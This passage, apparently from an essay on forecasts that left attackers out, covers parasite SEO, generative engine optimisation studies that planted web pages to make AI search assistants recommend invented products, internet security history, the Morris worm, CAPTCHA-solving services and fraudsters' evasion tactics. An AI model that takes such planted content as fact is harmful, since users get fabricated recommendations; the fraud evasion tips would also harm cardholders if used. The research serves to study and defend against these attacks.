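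Sellers also learned to use the reputations of established websites by publishing pages on them, a practice called "parasite SEO". The pages rank higher there than they would on the seller's own site. Page and colleagues had imagined sellers buying a link on an important site, whereas parasite SEO gives the seller a whole page. Google has a policy against the practice, which *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* defends in response to a European Commission investigation into the policy.

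### Buying a place in AI answers

Assistants such as ChatGPT can now search the web, read some of the pages and write an answer with references. Sellers pay firms to get their products into those answers, a service called *generative engine optimisation* (GEO). An ordinary-looking article is enough if the assistant finds it and relies on it, so the firms don't need to hide instructions to the AI in a page. In March 2026, a consumer-rights programme on Chinese state television showed a GEO service getting leading assistants to recommend a product that did not exist.

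In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one such operation. They paid a GEO firm to publish two articles about a fictitious company, then followed the accounts that posted them to others that promoted the same clients. On three Chinese platforms, they analysed 1,985 accounts with 466,357 articles that they classified as paid promotion. The typical account on Bilibili, the platform they studied most closely, had nine followers, so it depended on machines to find its articles. The researchers then asked nine Chinese and American assistants the kinds of questions that buyers ask. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that they could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by accounts they had identified, while the higher one counts every page that mentions the client, including some genuine coverage.

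In a larger set of questions, answers named the network's client 52% of the time and the leading brand in the category 68% of the time. A rate of 52% is high for a little-known brand, but some clients may have deserved their mentions. Tang and colleagues measured associations and do not claim that the articles caused the mentions.

Experiments with invented subjects give clearer evidence of cause. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published articles on sites that AI search engines often cite, with distinctive details that would let them recognise their material in an answer. They then questioned ten engines every day for a week.

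| Subject of the articles | Engines that cited them, out of 10 | Answers citing them, after an engine's first citation | Answers repeating the planted details, after an engine's first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented concept | 8 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| An invented product | 3 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| An opinion on a much-discussed topic | 3 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These percentages exclude engines that never cited the articles and, for the other engines, the days before they first cited one. Of all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The method worked best on subjects that nobody else had written about.

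*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested such gaps by planting one page on each of 56 thinly covered topics and asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about those topics in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page turned up in 31% of cases overall, and in 42.3% when its host site was easier for search engines to find. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used the page included a warning. The researchers assumed that something had already prompted the user to ask about the topic, which a real attacker would have to arrange.

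### What has changed since 1998

The cost of manipulation protects AI answers no better than it protected search results. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm published 13 posts within 28 minutes. Within another hour, the Chinese assistant Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. This single purchase is weak evidence of how often such orders succeed. Among the Chinese firms that published prices, subscriptions started at $280 a year. A seller who makes $20 on each sale would recover that with 14 extra sales.

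Search has also gone back to favouring important sites. The 20 sites that each AI search engine cited most accounted for between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. This resembles personalised PageRank, which gives a page little weight unless links lead to it from a trusted site. In 1998, a link on a trusted site usually meant that the site's owner had chosen to put it there or had sold the space. But Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms that AI search engines cite, and found low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them. An article posted on one of those 15 benefits from the site's reputation even though no editor chose it.

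The arithmetic of link farms applies less well to AI search, and a forecaster who relied on it there would overestimate the effect of publishing more pages. In the uniform version of PageRank, a thousand pages on the seller's own servers were worth a thousand times as much as one. Liu and colleagues published 40 posts on a blog they hosted themselves, and no engine cited any of them within a week. When they used a platform that the engines tended to cite, 20 articles earned about five times as many citations as one, although the set of 20 was about a different topic from the single article. Among 14 clients with long-running campaigns, Tang and colleagues found no relation between how many articles a client had published and how often assistants named it, and a separate test of 40 clients gave the same result.

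A page's position in the results matters much more. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) saved real search results for 225 products and replaced the main brand in some of the pages with a fake one. They then asked 12 language models for recommendations. When they altered only the first result, the two most easily fooled models recommended the fake brand 27% of the time. When they altered a single page further down, the models they tested did so only 1% to 4% of the time. When they altered the top three, the rate ranged from 13.3% to 73.8%, depending on the model. Models resisted better where they knew the real brands, so the average was 22.8% for phones and computers but 81.7% for restaurants.

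These rates assume that the attacker already holds the top positions. To estimate how often a real attack would succeed, a forecaster has to multiply the rates by the chance of reaching those positions. That chance isn't negligible, because more than half of the first-ranked pages were on sites where any account holder can post. Newer models may do better than those in the study, but within a family of models the larger one was often easier to fool.

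Rewording a page can also raise its ranking, though not on every engine. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) made six versions of a product page for each of 80 fictional brands, one plain and five rewritten by different GEO methods. By chance, each version would come first about 17% of the time. The version written with the best method came first 66.3% of the time on Gemini, 67.5% on Grok and 76.3% on ChatGPT, whose own rankings the researchers had used to improve the text. Claude, which received the same text directly and not as web pages, usually put that version last. The researchers gave every engine the versions to compare, so the experiment doesn't show whether an engine would have found them on its own. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, notes that results also depend on the date, the user's location and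 the phrasing of the question.

These studies avoid one part of the 1998 error, because none of them calls a system immune to manipulation, and those that test defences report the failures. Luo and Chen tested four defences. Telling the models to be sceptical made the closed-source ones easier to fool, by 24 percentage points on average. Two filters, one checking whether sources agreed with each other and the other whether they agreed with the model's own knowledge, worked only at the expense of suppressing more than half of the legitimate recommendations. Ranking pages by credibility helped every model but removed only a sixth of the fakes. Genuine information on the web was sometimes a better defence. When Tang and colleagues asked assistants about a stock-advice firm that the network promoted, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalised it.

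The GEO firms are adapting as well. The television programme in March 2026 had used ranked lists as its example of manipulation. On Bilibili, articles with ranking titles fell from 50% of the network's promotions in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question became more common. A campaign for one bicycle brand kept publishing ranked lists until the end of August, then mostly stopped within days. Many of its new articles called rankings or AI answers misleading, then claimed to explain where the brand really stood. Tang and colleagues cannot tell whether the firms were avoiding detection or their clients had asked for something different. Either way, a filter for ranked lists would have caught 74% of that campaign's articles between March and August, and 11% in the first days of September.

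The researchers recommend looking for coordination between accounts, because the network repeatedly published the same titles on different platforms, often within an hour. That would probably work better than filtering titles, at least at first. But a GEO firm could respond by spacing out its posts and paying for more varied text, so forecasting how well the defence will work requires estimating what those changes would cost.

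## Malware and online fraud: a network planned for trusted users

Email and web search both run on the internet, whose designers planned for equipment failures and, because the Defense Department was paying, for wartime losses. *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) ranks the goals behind the internet's protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. The first goal was to connect existing networks, and the next was to keep messages flowing when parts of the system failed. None of the six goals that follow is to protect users from one another.

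In 2015 Clark told *The Washington Post* that the designers had known there were untrustworthy people and "thought we could exclude them". Vint Cerf, who designed the core protocols with Robert Kahn, told the newspaper that they hadn't focused on how someone might wreck the system on purpose.

At first, it was realistic to keep untrusted people off the network. The ARPANET had 37 nodes in 1973, and few organisations qualified to join. David Walden, who helped build the machines that carried its messages, says in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019) that anyone who misbehaved would have lost their job. An attacker therefore risked their career for very little gain, but only if someone could identify them. At a seminar in January 1972, the computer scientist Peter Denning wanted the network to identify whoever was trying to log in to a computer, like caller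 ID on a telephone. Most people in the room opposed the idea, and users kept the right to stay anonymous.

The military planned differently for its own traffic. The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy that work on encryption for a defence and intelligence network began in 1973 and that the system was running by 1976. In 1983 the military decided that the ARPANET had grown large enough to be a security risk and moved its computers to a separate network.

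Everyone else had to rely on the individual computers for protection. Cerf explains in eWeek's *Why Vint Cerf Thinks Net Security Should Go Back to the Future* (2014) that each computer was supposed to defend itself and refuse to communicate with anyone it couldn't verify. But computer makers had thought even less about attackers than the network's designers had.

### Warnings from 1967 to 1984

Willis Ware asked in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967) whether a foreign intelligence service might target a computer network. Ware worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, and presented the paper at a conference two years before the ARPANET carried its first message.

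The journalist Fred Kaplan later asked the former director of ARPA, the agency that built the network, about Ware's warning. According to *Going dark* (2016), an interview with Kaplan in The Long + Short, the director's team had begged not to have a security requirement, comparing it to telling the Wright brothers that their first plane had to carry 20 passengers for 50 miles. The team also thought the Russians would need decades to learn how to break in.

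Ware later chaired a task force on the problem. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concludes that existing technology could protect a shared computer if every user had a security clearance and worked at a guarded terminal on a protected line, but not if uncleared users connected over ordinary lines. The task force expected some attacks to come from people with legitimate accounts. If files had four-digit access codes, for example, a user could guess a number and explore whatever file it opened. The hardest systems to protect were those on which users could write their own programs.

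Few people could read this. The Defense Department classified the report as Confidential, although its foreword says that everything in it was available in a well-stocked technical library. Ware (2000) says the report stayed classified for nine years. But secrecy doesn't explain why ARPA did so little, because Lawrence Roberts, who ran the ARPANET, sat on the task force's steering group.

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and asked the consultant James Anderson and a panel of specialists what that would take. They reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) that manufacturers had designed for "a benign environment" and presumed that any violation was an accident. The manufacturers had dismissed deliberate attacks as unrealistic for commercial customers, who made up most of their market. "Tiger teams" of friendly experts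 had been trying to break into such systems, and every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded.

Anderson warned that repairing these systems one flaw at a time would not make them secure, because a tiger team can't show that it has found every flaw. The panel wanted manufacturers to build new systems around a *reference monitor*, which checks a program's every attempt to use data or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough to test completely. One Honeywell operating system of the time had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test in full. Anderson also predicted that an attacker who controlled one computer on a network might compromise all the others, because they accepted its messages as valid.

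The plan required manufacturers to redesign their products for a threat most of their customers weren't worried about. The Defense Department eventually published security standards, but Bellovin (2007) points out in *The Future of Internet Security* that they were intended for the shared computers of the 1970s.

By 1973 the attackers included teenagers, though ARPA's staff had worried about Russians. In *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (1973), the network engineer Bob Metcalfe told the ARPANET's users that two high-school students in Los Angeles had got hold of the master password for one computer, and that other people had crashed at least two more under suspicious circumstances. He blamed easily guessed passwords, such as first names or the computer's name spelled backwards. The phone numbers for dialling into the network also circulated widely, and callers did not have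 to identify themselves.

In RFC 602, Metcalfe wrote that he suspected the number of dangerous security violations was growing. He advised readers not to wait for someone else to solve the problem, but he did not propose a remedy. The network did not get a central team to deal with attacks for another 15 years. ARPA's forecast may have been reasonable for a foreign intelligence service, but it left out people who could break in with only a telephone and a guessed password.

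In *Computer Viruses* (1984), Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, warned about programs that spread by themselves. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly modified. He had tested one by hiding it in a program that other users of a shared university computer would want to run. In all five trials, the virus gave him complete control of the system within an hour, and once within five minutes.

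Cohen also proved that no program can identify every virus without making mistakes. If someone had a perfect detector, a virus writer could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the result is "not a virus". If the result is "virus", the program does nothing, so the detector is wrong either way. The proof doesn't rule out a detector that catches nearly all the viruses people actually write. But because a virus can modify its copies, a forecaster should have expected any detector to need regular updates.

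The computer's administrators responded by banning further security experiments, which stopped Cohen but left the weakness in place.

### The Morris worm

In December 1987, a program that drew a Christmas tree on the screen spread between IBM computers by sending itself to the contacts of each user who ran it. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a *worm*, a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone's help.

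The appeal court's ruling in *United States v. Morris* (1991) describes four ways the worm got into computers. It used a bug in Sendmail, a program that transfers email, and another in finger, a program that looks up information about users. It entered computers that accepted users from certain other machines without a password. It also guessed passwords, and its first guesses included the user's own name and the account name spelled backwards.

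Earlier writers had described most of these weaknesses. Metcalfe had complained about such passwords 15 years before, and Anderson about computers that trusted one another. The finger program did not check the length of a request, so an overlong one could overwrite neighbouring memory with an attacker's instructions. Bellovin quotes a 1980 lecture in which the computer scientist Tony Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that programmers still left out such checks.

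Much of the worm's damage came from a precaution against a defence that nobody was yet using. Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, so it checked whether each computer was already running a copy. Administrators could have programmed their computers to falsely report that they were, so the worm copied itself anyway every seventh time it got that report. A computer that reported a copy 70 times would end up with ten extra copies. According to the court, Morris had underestimated how often the worm would make this check. The extra copies overloaded computers until many stopped working.

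The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later wrote that this figure came from someone's guesses that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected 10% of them. The true number could easily be half or double that. The court estimated that dealing with the worm cost between $200 and more than $53,000 per site.

The worm prompted action where the earlier warnings had not. A court convicted Morris under a 1986 computer fraud law and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. In an email discussion among internet veterans titled *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, Denny (2026) notes that the CERT Coordination Center, which helps organisations respond to attacks, opened at Carnegie Mellon University in the same month as the worm, at the request of ARPA's successor, DARPA. In the same discussion,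 Crocker (2026) recalls proposing that every internet standard include a section on security. According to Carpenter (2026), such sections became normal around 1989, but most were very weak for many years. Standards writers often used the sentence that became the discussion's title.

Following the Defense Department's standards might not have stopped the worm. Bellovin reread the main one, known as the Orange Book, and concluded that nothing in it would have. A more experienced colleague disagreed, because one of its higher grades requires a thorough search for bugs.

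Morris made no money from the worm, and most other early attackers weren't trying to make any. Clark (2008), in *What Would a More Secure Future Look Like?*, calls the early attacks "almost playful" but says that organised crime and cyber-warfare had since taken over. Bellovin observed in 2007 that spammers, password thieves and stock swindlers were paying hackers, and that worms that could bring down the network had become rare because they were bad for business. A hijacked computer earns money only while it keeps working. Someone who forecast later attacks from the Morris worm would have expected bigger outages and could have missed the millions of computers that sent spam while running normally.

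### CAPTCHAs and the people paid to solve them

Criminals who want thousands of email accounts use programs to open them. To block these programs, many websites ask visitors to pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for a person and hard for a computer, such as typing out distorted letters. In *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues described this as a win-win, because either the test works or somebody writes a program that can pass it and so solves a useful problem in artificial intelligence.

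That leaves out attackers who pay people to take the test. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Marti Motoyama, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues studied the services that sell this labour. The attacker's program sends the picture to the service, a worker types the answer, and the program enters it on the website while the page is still open. The cheapest services charged about $1 per thousand solutions, and some workers earned about half that.

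At that price, a CAPTCHA adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of an attempt. Whether that deters an attacker depends on how often they have to solve one. The Storm botnet's pharmacy spam earned the spammer about $3.90 in commission per million messages. If every message required a CAPTCHA, solving them would cost $1,000 per million messages, about 250 times the commission. If the spammer needs only one CAPTCHA to open an email account, the commission covers that cost after about 260 messages. Messages from an ordinary email account would probably get past filters more often than Storm's did, so the real number may be lower.

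The "human challenge" that Gates proposed for email could therefore have made this kind of spam unprofitable, even if spammers hired people to solve the challenges. The same puzzle on a sign-up page costs them little. Motoyama and colleagues likewise argue that we should judge a CAPTCHA by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects.

### How fraudsters adapt to detection

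Banks and online shops look for fraud by comparing each purchase with the customer's usual behaviour and with known frauds. In *Displacing big data*, Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton collected cases in which criminals got around these checks.

People who bought airline tickets with stolen cards, for example, booked shortly before departure so that the plane would leave before anyone confirmed the fraud. They usually bought one-way tickets. When detection systems began to treat those as a warning sign, the fraudsters started booking return flights they did not intend to take, since the extra fare cost them nothing. As card checks improved, other fraudsters switched to stealing loyalty points or travel agents' passwords. They also recommended to one another small travel agencies that could not afford fraud detection, and some family-run firms went out of business as a result.

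Other fraudsters imitated the cardholder. Tutorials on criminal forums told readers to match their computer's language, time zone and apparent location to the victim's, and to avoid shopping when it was the middle of the night where the victim lived. Some fraudsters placed an innocent-looking order, waited for the shop to approve it and then asked to change it to what they wanted. Others looked for inside help, and one forum user pointed out that a credit reporting company was hiring data-entry staff.

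Criminals also interfere with the data that detection systems learn from. Email providers use customers' reports to teach their filters what counts as spam, so spammers falsely report that their own messages are not spam. The providers then have to build a second system to find the false reports.

Hutchings and colleagues compare this arms race to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to keep running to stay in the same place. But they chose these cases because criminals had found a way round the system, so the cases can't show how often detection fails or how much fraud it prevents. The companies also have an advantage because they know far more about their customers' behaviour than criminals do. Criminals may also be unable to run enough tests to learn how a detector works.

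Even a company that knows how to stop a fraud may decide not to. Suppose a travel agency takes 1,000 last-minute bookings, of which 1% are fraudulent. It earns $20 on each honest booking and loses $400 on each fraudulent one. Refusing all last-minute bookings would save $4,000 in fraud but give up $19,800 in earnings. The agency would gain from refusing them only if more than about 5% were fraudulent, so fraudsters can keep using last-minute bookings as long as their share stays below that.

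When someone uses a stolen card online, the shop usually bears the loss, but it has to ask the cardholder's bank whether the purchase is genuine. The bank has no money at stake, so it may be slow to answer. A forecaster who knows only how accurate a detection system is will underestimate the losses, because accuracy doesn't account for this delay.

### What victims report losing

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, a third more than in 2023. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) counted $12.5 billion in reported fraud losses for the same year, up by a quarter. The two totals overlap because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI. The FTC's total also covers fraud that began with a phone call or a letter, while the FBI's includes losses by businesses.

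Both agencies rely on what victims report, and many victims report nothing. When the FTC tried to correct for this, it estimated that the true total for 2023 was between about $24 billion and $158 billion. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of victims report their losses.

Changes in reported losses are also hard to interpret. The FTC received about the same number of fraud reports in 2024 as in 2023, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Fraudsters may have become more convincing, or people who lost money may have become more likely to report it. The figures are good evidence that online fraud is a very large business, but they don't reliably show how quickly it is growing.

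### Would a more secure network have caught on?

Cerf has defended the decision to launch the internet without built-in security. In the South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws*, Cerf argues that people might not have adopted a secure network because it would have been too hard to use. Inventors Digest's *Little-known facts about the internet's origins and its 2 main creators* adds that most of the early users were students, who in Cerf's view would not have bothered. Cerf also believes that security "is retrofittable" and cites the encryption that websites added later.

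Cerf has also said that stopping to add public-key cryptography, which lets people encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key, would have delayed a project that had already taken five years (Sjouwerman, 2019, *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*). Sjouwerman also cites an account in which the National Security Agency (NSA) resisted Cerf and Kahn's attempt to build encryption into the protocols. According to Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*, Cerf was working on a secure network for the NSA in the mid-1970s and could not share its classified technology with colleagues.

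These explanations are compatible, but if the NSA stood in the way, the designers were not simply choosing popularity over security. The claim about adoption also can't be tested. The military's encrypted network isn't evidence either way, because its users had no other choice.

Encryption also may not have helped much. Denning still thinks that knowing who was behind a connection would have prevented many attacks. But Bellovin argues that most security failures come from faulty software, not the internet's design, and that very few come from a lack of cryptography. The cases here mostly support Bellovin. Encrypting traffic would not have stopped the Morris worm, which used software bugs and weak passwords, and would not stop a fraudster with a stolen card number. Identity checks would have helped more, although hijacked computers would have weakened them, as with email.

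Cerf's argument is about features that would have made the network harder to use. It does not apply to measures that would hardly have put anyone off joining, such as rejecting passwords that were just a first name, or setting up a team like CERT in 1973 instead of 1988.

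## How often forecasts left attackers out, and when they overstated them

People retell Gates's promise to end spam, and the claim that PageRank was "virtually immune" to manipulation, because both went wrong. Forecasts that got attackers right are retold less often, so famous misses can't show how common it was to leave attackers out. Some writers overstate the omission. *Future Scenarios and Challenges for Security and Privacy* (Williams, Axon and colleagues, 2018) says that the internet "was not predicted to face malicious intent", but Ware had warned about spies on computer networks before the ARPANET carried a message. Warnings from a few specialists don't show what most forecasters did either, so we need a large collection of forecasts that weren't chosen for their mistakes.

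### What people predicted between 1990 and 1995

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* contains more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people. Janna Anderson, a professor at the university, compiled it in 2003 with 65 students, who searched books, articles and speeches for predictions about the internet. They included any prediction they found and did not grade its accuracy. Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, the head of MIT's Media Lab, are slightly over-represented because both had written books of predictions.

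Two of the database's categories are "Crime/Fraud/Terrorism" and "Viruses/Worms". Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early '90s Predictions Database* explains the categories but doesn't give the number of entries in each. The totals would be a poor measure of how often forecasts mentioned attackers, because the cataloguers put each prediction in only one category and had none for spam. They filed a warning about email fraud under "E-mail", so a count of the crime entries would miss it. The same count would include a 1993 article about using the network to find a kidnapped girl.

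Some articles also appear many times. At least four of the crime entries come from one 1995 article, "Policing Cyberspace", and at least eight of the virus entries come from *Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell, 1995), a feature in *Wired*. *Viruses Are Good for You* describes viruses and antivirus software as being in a "coevolutionary arms race", which is a better account of adaptation than most forecasters gave, but it mainly argues that self-replicating programs could be useful. Anyone who counted each entry as a warning would therefore count this one largely favourable article as at least eight warnings about viruses.

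A smaller study allows a rough count of the forecasts that mentioned attackers. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, collected 244 predictions from 1993 to 1995, mostly from *The New York Times*, *Wired* and other newspapers and magazines. They list five under security and four under spam, together just under 4% of the total. One of the nine is about a network access policy, not attackers. All four spam predictions come from one *New York Times* article of May 1994.

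This is a minimum, because other categories contain attackers too. The military uses category, for example, includes the futurist Alvin Toffler's warning of "micro-weaponry". Book and Frontani write that "little was predicted in the area of security or privacy", but a page later they say that people frequently predicted hackers would destroy privacy. Even if the other categories held another nine predictions about attackers, more than nine in ten of the 244 would still leave attackers out.

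Many of those omissions did no harm. A prediction that public libraries would offer free internet access didn't need to mention criminals. The omission matters more in forecasts about money. In 1994, a *Wired* writer predicted that people would download money from their bank into a "virtual wallet" and spend it online. The prediction, as Book and Frontani quote it, doesn't mention thieves. But Book and Frontani found that people who discussed trade between businesses often raised security. A *Newsweek* essayist doubted that online shopping would take off, partly because there was no trustworthy way to send money.

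These writers tended to treat crime as a reason online commerce might not happen. In a 1994 issue of *Infosecurity News*, one forecaster expected that if attackers hit banks, small firms and home users, people would decide online services weren't worth it. The attacks came, but people kept signing up. Commerce and crime grew together, which few of the forecasts quoted here predicted.

### What the people who named attackers expected

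When Elon University later compared the database with a survey question about attacks on networks, it reported that the commentary "skews in agreement" with the idea that malicious attacks could happen. This is consistent with the low count in the press, because most people who made predictions about the internet did not mention attackers, and most of those who did thought the threat was real. Those who played down the threat were often arguing against government plans to weaken encryption. One of them pointed out that terrorism had killed two Americans in 1992 and six in 1993, and asked whether that justified giving up everyone's privacy.

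Some warnings were very good. In a 1995 interview that Elon University quotes, Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said that an armed criminal threatens one victim, while a criminal on a network can attack "a million people at a time". That reach is why attacks become profitable as a network grows. In a 1994 book on firewalls, Steven Bellovin and William Cheswick wrote that the security problem would change but would not go away.

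Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, warned about email fraud in a 1994 paper on crime and encryption. She noted that on many systems it was easy to send a message that appeared to come from somebody else, and wrote that email fraud "could become a serious problem" once companies negotiated million-dollar contracts by email. She had identified both the weakness and what would make it worth exploiting. Criminals now commit much the same fraud by posing as a supplier or an executive and asking a company to send a payment to a new account. But by saying only that the problem "could" become serious, Denning committed herself to very little, and she gave no date or amount.

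The table shows how some less careful forecasts turned out.

| Year | Forecast | What followed | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Viruses are "unlikely to overwhelm us" and will probably come under control "eventually" | Defenders contain most malware, but it is still a large business | None that anyone could prove, since it has no date | Elon University |
| 1994 | If spam becomes widespread, "it will destroy the Network" | Spam reached about nine tenths of email, and the network kept running | Scale | Book and Frontani |
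| 1994 | A "virtual war" solely to destroy or protect information | Most attackers wanted money | Kind | Book and Frontani |
| 1994 | Attacks may put people off online services | The attacks came, and online services kept growing | Scale of the effect | Elon University |
| 1995 | "Criminals will love digital cash" | Ransomware gangs demand cryptocurrency | None | Elon University |

Tony Rutkowski, who thought spam would destroy the network, was executive director of the Internet Society. In the same newspaper article, Neil Guy, a user in British Columbia, made a better forecast about Usenet, a system of public discussion groups. Guy expected abuse to grow exponentially and people to install "various mechanisms to control it", which would prevent a collapse but leave Usenet less open than before. His forecast included the defenders' response, which Rutkowski's left out, and email later developed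 much as Guy had expected Usenet to. Both were reacting to spam that had already begun, so neither predicted that it would start.

### The devastating attack expected by 2014

Elon University's *The future of the Internet* (2005) reports a 2004 survey of nearly 1,300 technology experts and scholars, run with the Pew Internet & American Life Project. Two-thirds agreed that the country's power grid or its information networks would suffer at least one "devastating attack" within ten years.

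No cyberattack had blacked out any part of the American grid by the end of 2014. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, but the utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Thieves took about 40 million payment card numbers from the retailer Target later that year. Abroad, a virus wiped some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. The first blackout known to have been caused by hackers came in December 2015 in Ukraine, where about 225,000 customers lost power for a few hours.

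On a natural reading, the majority was wrong, because the Target theft was expensive but did not devastate the network. One could still defend the experts, since the survey never defined "devastating". They also stated only whether they agreed with the prediction, not how likely they thought an attack was. An expert who put the chance at 55% and one who put it at 99% would both have agreed, but only the second would have been badly wrong. The UK cyber agency's later forecasts about AI are easier to judge because they give degrees of likelihood.

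The question also focused respondents on a single spectacular event. Some instead predicted that serious attacks would become a regular part of life, and they were closer to the truth. During those ten years, the Storm botnet and others like it sent spam from hijacked computers that mostly kept working.

Security specialists made a similar mistake about worms. Code Red spread quickly in 2001 and SQL Slammer spread even faster in 2003, so analysts predicted still faster and more destructive worms. Researchers described "Warhol worms", which would infect most vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes, and "flash worms", which would need only seconds. A speaker at the 2007 Black Hat security conference called these "extremely good academic papers, but never incarnated" and asked where all the worms were. The analysts had extrapolated from what worms could do without asking who would gain from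 releasing one. Destructive worms did return in 2017 with WannaCry and NotPetya, but too late to make the forecasts of the early 2000s right.

People can still overlook attackers when they look back at old forecasts. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) reviewed eight predictions about life in 2020 from later Elon and Pew surveys. None is about attackers, although one survey had asked whether people who rejected technology might turn violent. A couple of the experts they interviewed mentioned hackers or "bad actors" in passing. But the futurist Jamais Cascio named the internet's effect on emotion as something he had "entirely missed".

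### An accuracy score that can't detect omissions

Another way to test forecasters is to check how many of their predictions came true. Kott and Perconti (2018) did this in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, using forecasts from the 1990s, nearly all of them about the year 2020. They drew 81 statements from five sources, including a think-tank report, a US Army project and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A statement such as "a mortar round will be precision guided" counted as entirely true if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world.

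The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for physical technology, and those about cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.94. These scores are impressive for forecasts made 20 years or more in advance, even though Kott and Perconti treated "X is possible if research goes well" as a plain prediction of X.

They also did not count *false negatives*, meaning technologies that appeared without anyone in the sample having predicted them, and they call this limitation "profound." They consider such a miss just as serious as a false prediction, because a country could face "a catastrophic surprise at the hands of an adversary" who had acquired the technology.

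This gap affects any study that scores only what forecasters wrote down, and it makes omitted attackers particularly hard to detect. Suppose someone in 1990 made ten predictions about email, including that it would be cheap, worldwide and open to everyone, and nine came true. The score is 0.9 whether or not the forecaster foresaw spam. Other omissions sometimes lower the score. For example, a forecaster who missed the smartphone might have wrongly predicted a great future for the pocket organiser. But spam doesn't make any of the nine correct predictions false. Spammers depend on email being cheap, worldwide and open, so the forecaster gets credit for predicting the conditions that attracted them.

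The scoring rule leaves out adversaries in a second way. Kott and Perconti deliberately judged whether a technology was ready separately from the politics and conduct of war. A forecast that swarms of armed drones could destroy ground targets would count as true even if every army had learned to jam them, or if only the enemy had them. That is a reasonable way to judge a capability forecast, but a score of 0.94 for cyber warfare does not measure how well anyone predicted actual cyberattacks.

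### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most internet users get through a year unharmed, though hardly any would if attackers used all of the many weaknesses that security experts find. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011).

Florêncio and Herley argue that when attackers target huge numbers of people at once, their earnings depend on the defences of the whole population, because they use the same method on everyone. Someone with a terrible password may be safe because too few other people have one like it to make the attack profitable. For these attackers, Florêncio and Herley reject the common view that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, which implies that anyone with one serious weakness should expect to become a victim. According to notes from a talk they gave, their model compares a population of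 users with a population of attackers, rather than one user with one attacker.

The paper gives the example of an attacker who uses dogs' names to break into bank accounts. Some people use their dog's name as a password or as the answer to a security question, so knowing it would occasionally open an account. Suppose finding each name costs the attacker 50 cents of labor, one name in 10,000 opens an account, and each opened account yields $1,000. Attacking a million users would then cost $500,000 and open 100 accounts, yielding $100,000, for a loss of $400,000. In the paper's words, a strategy that looks simple in isolation "leads to bankruptcy in expectation".

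Many forecasts, including some early warnings about Mac malware, overstated the threat because they predicted attacks that were possible but unprofitable on average.

However, this argument applies only to attackers who want money from a large number of people. A spy or a stalker with a single target might spend a week learning the name of the target's dog. The argument also depends on prices. If a language model could find the names for five cents each by reading public posts, the cost would fall to $50,000 and the same attack would make a $50,000 profit. So a forecaster who dismisses an attack as unprofitable should say which cost makes it unprofitable, and check that cost again later.

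### Election deepfakes in 2024 and 2026

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that *deepfakes*, realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI, would mislead voters on a large scale. In January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said that AI was amplifying them. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections.

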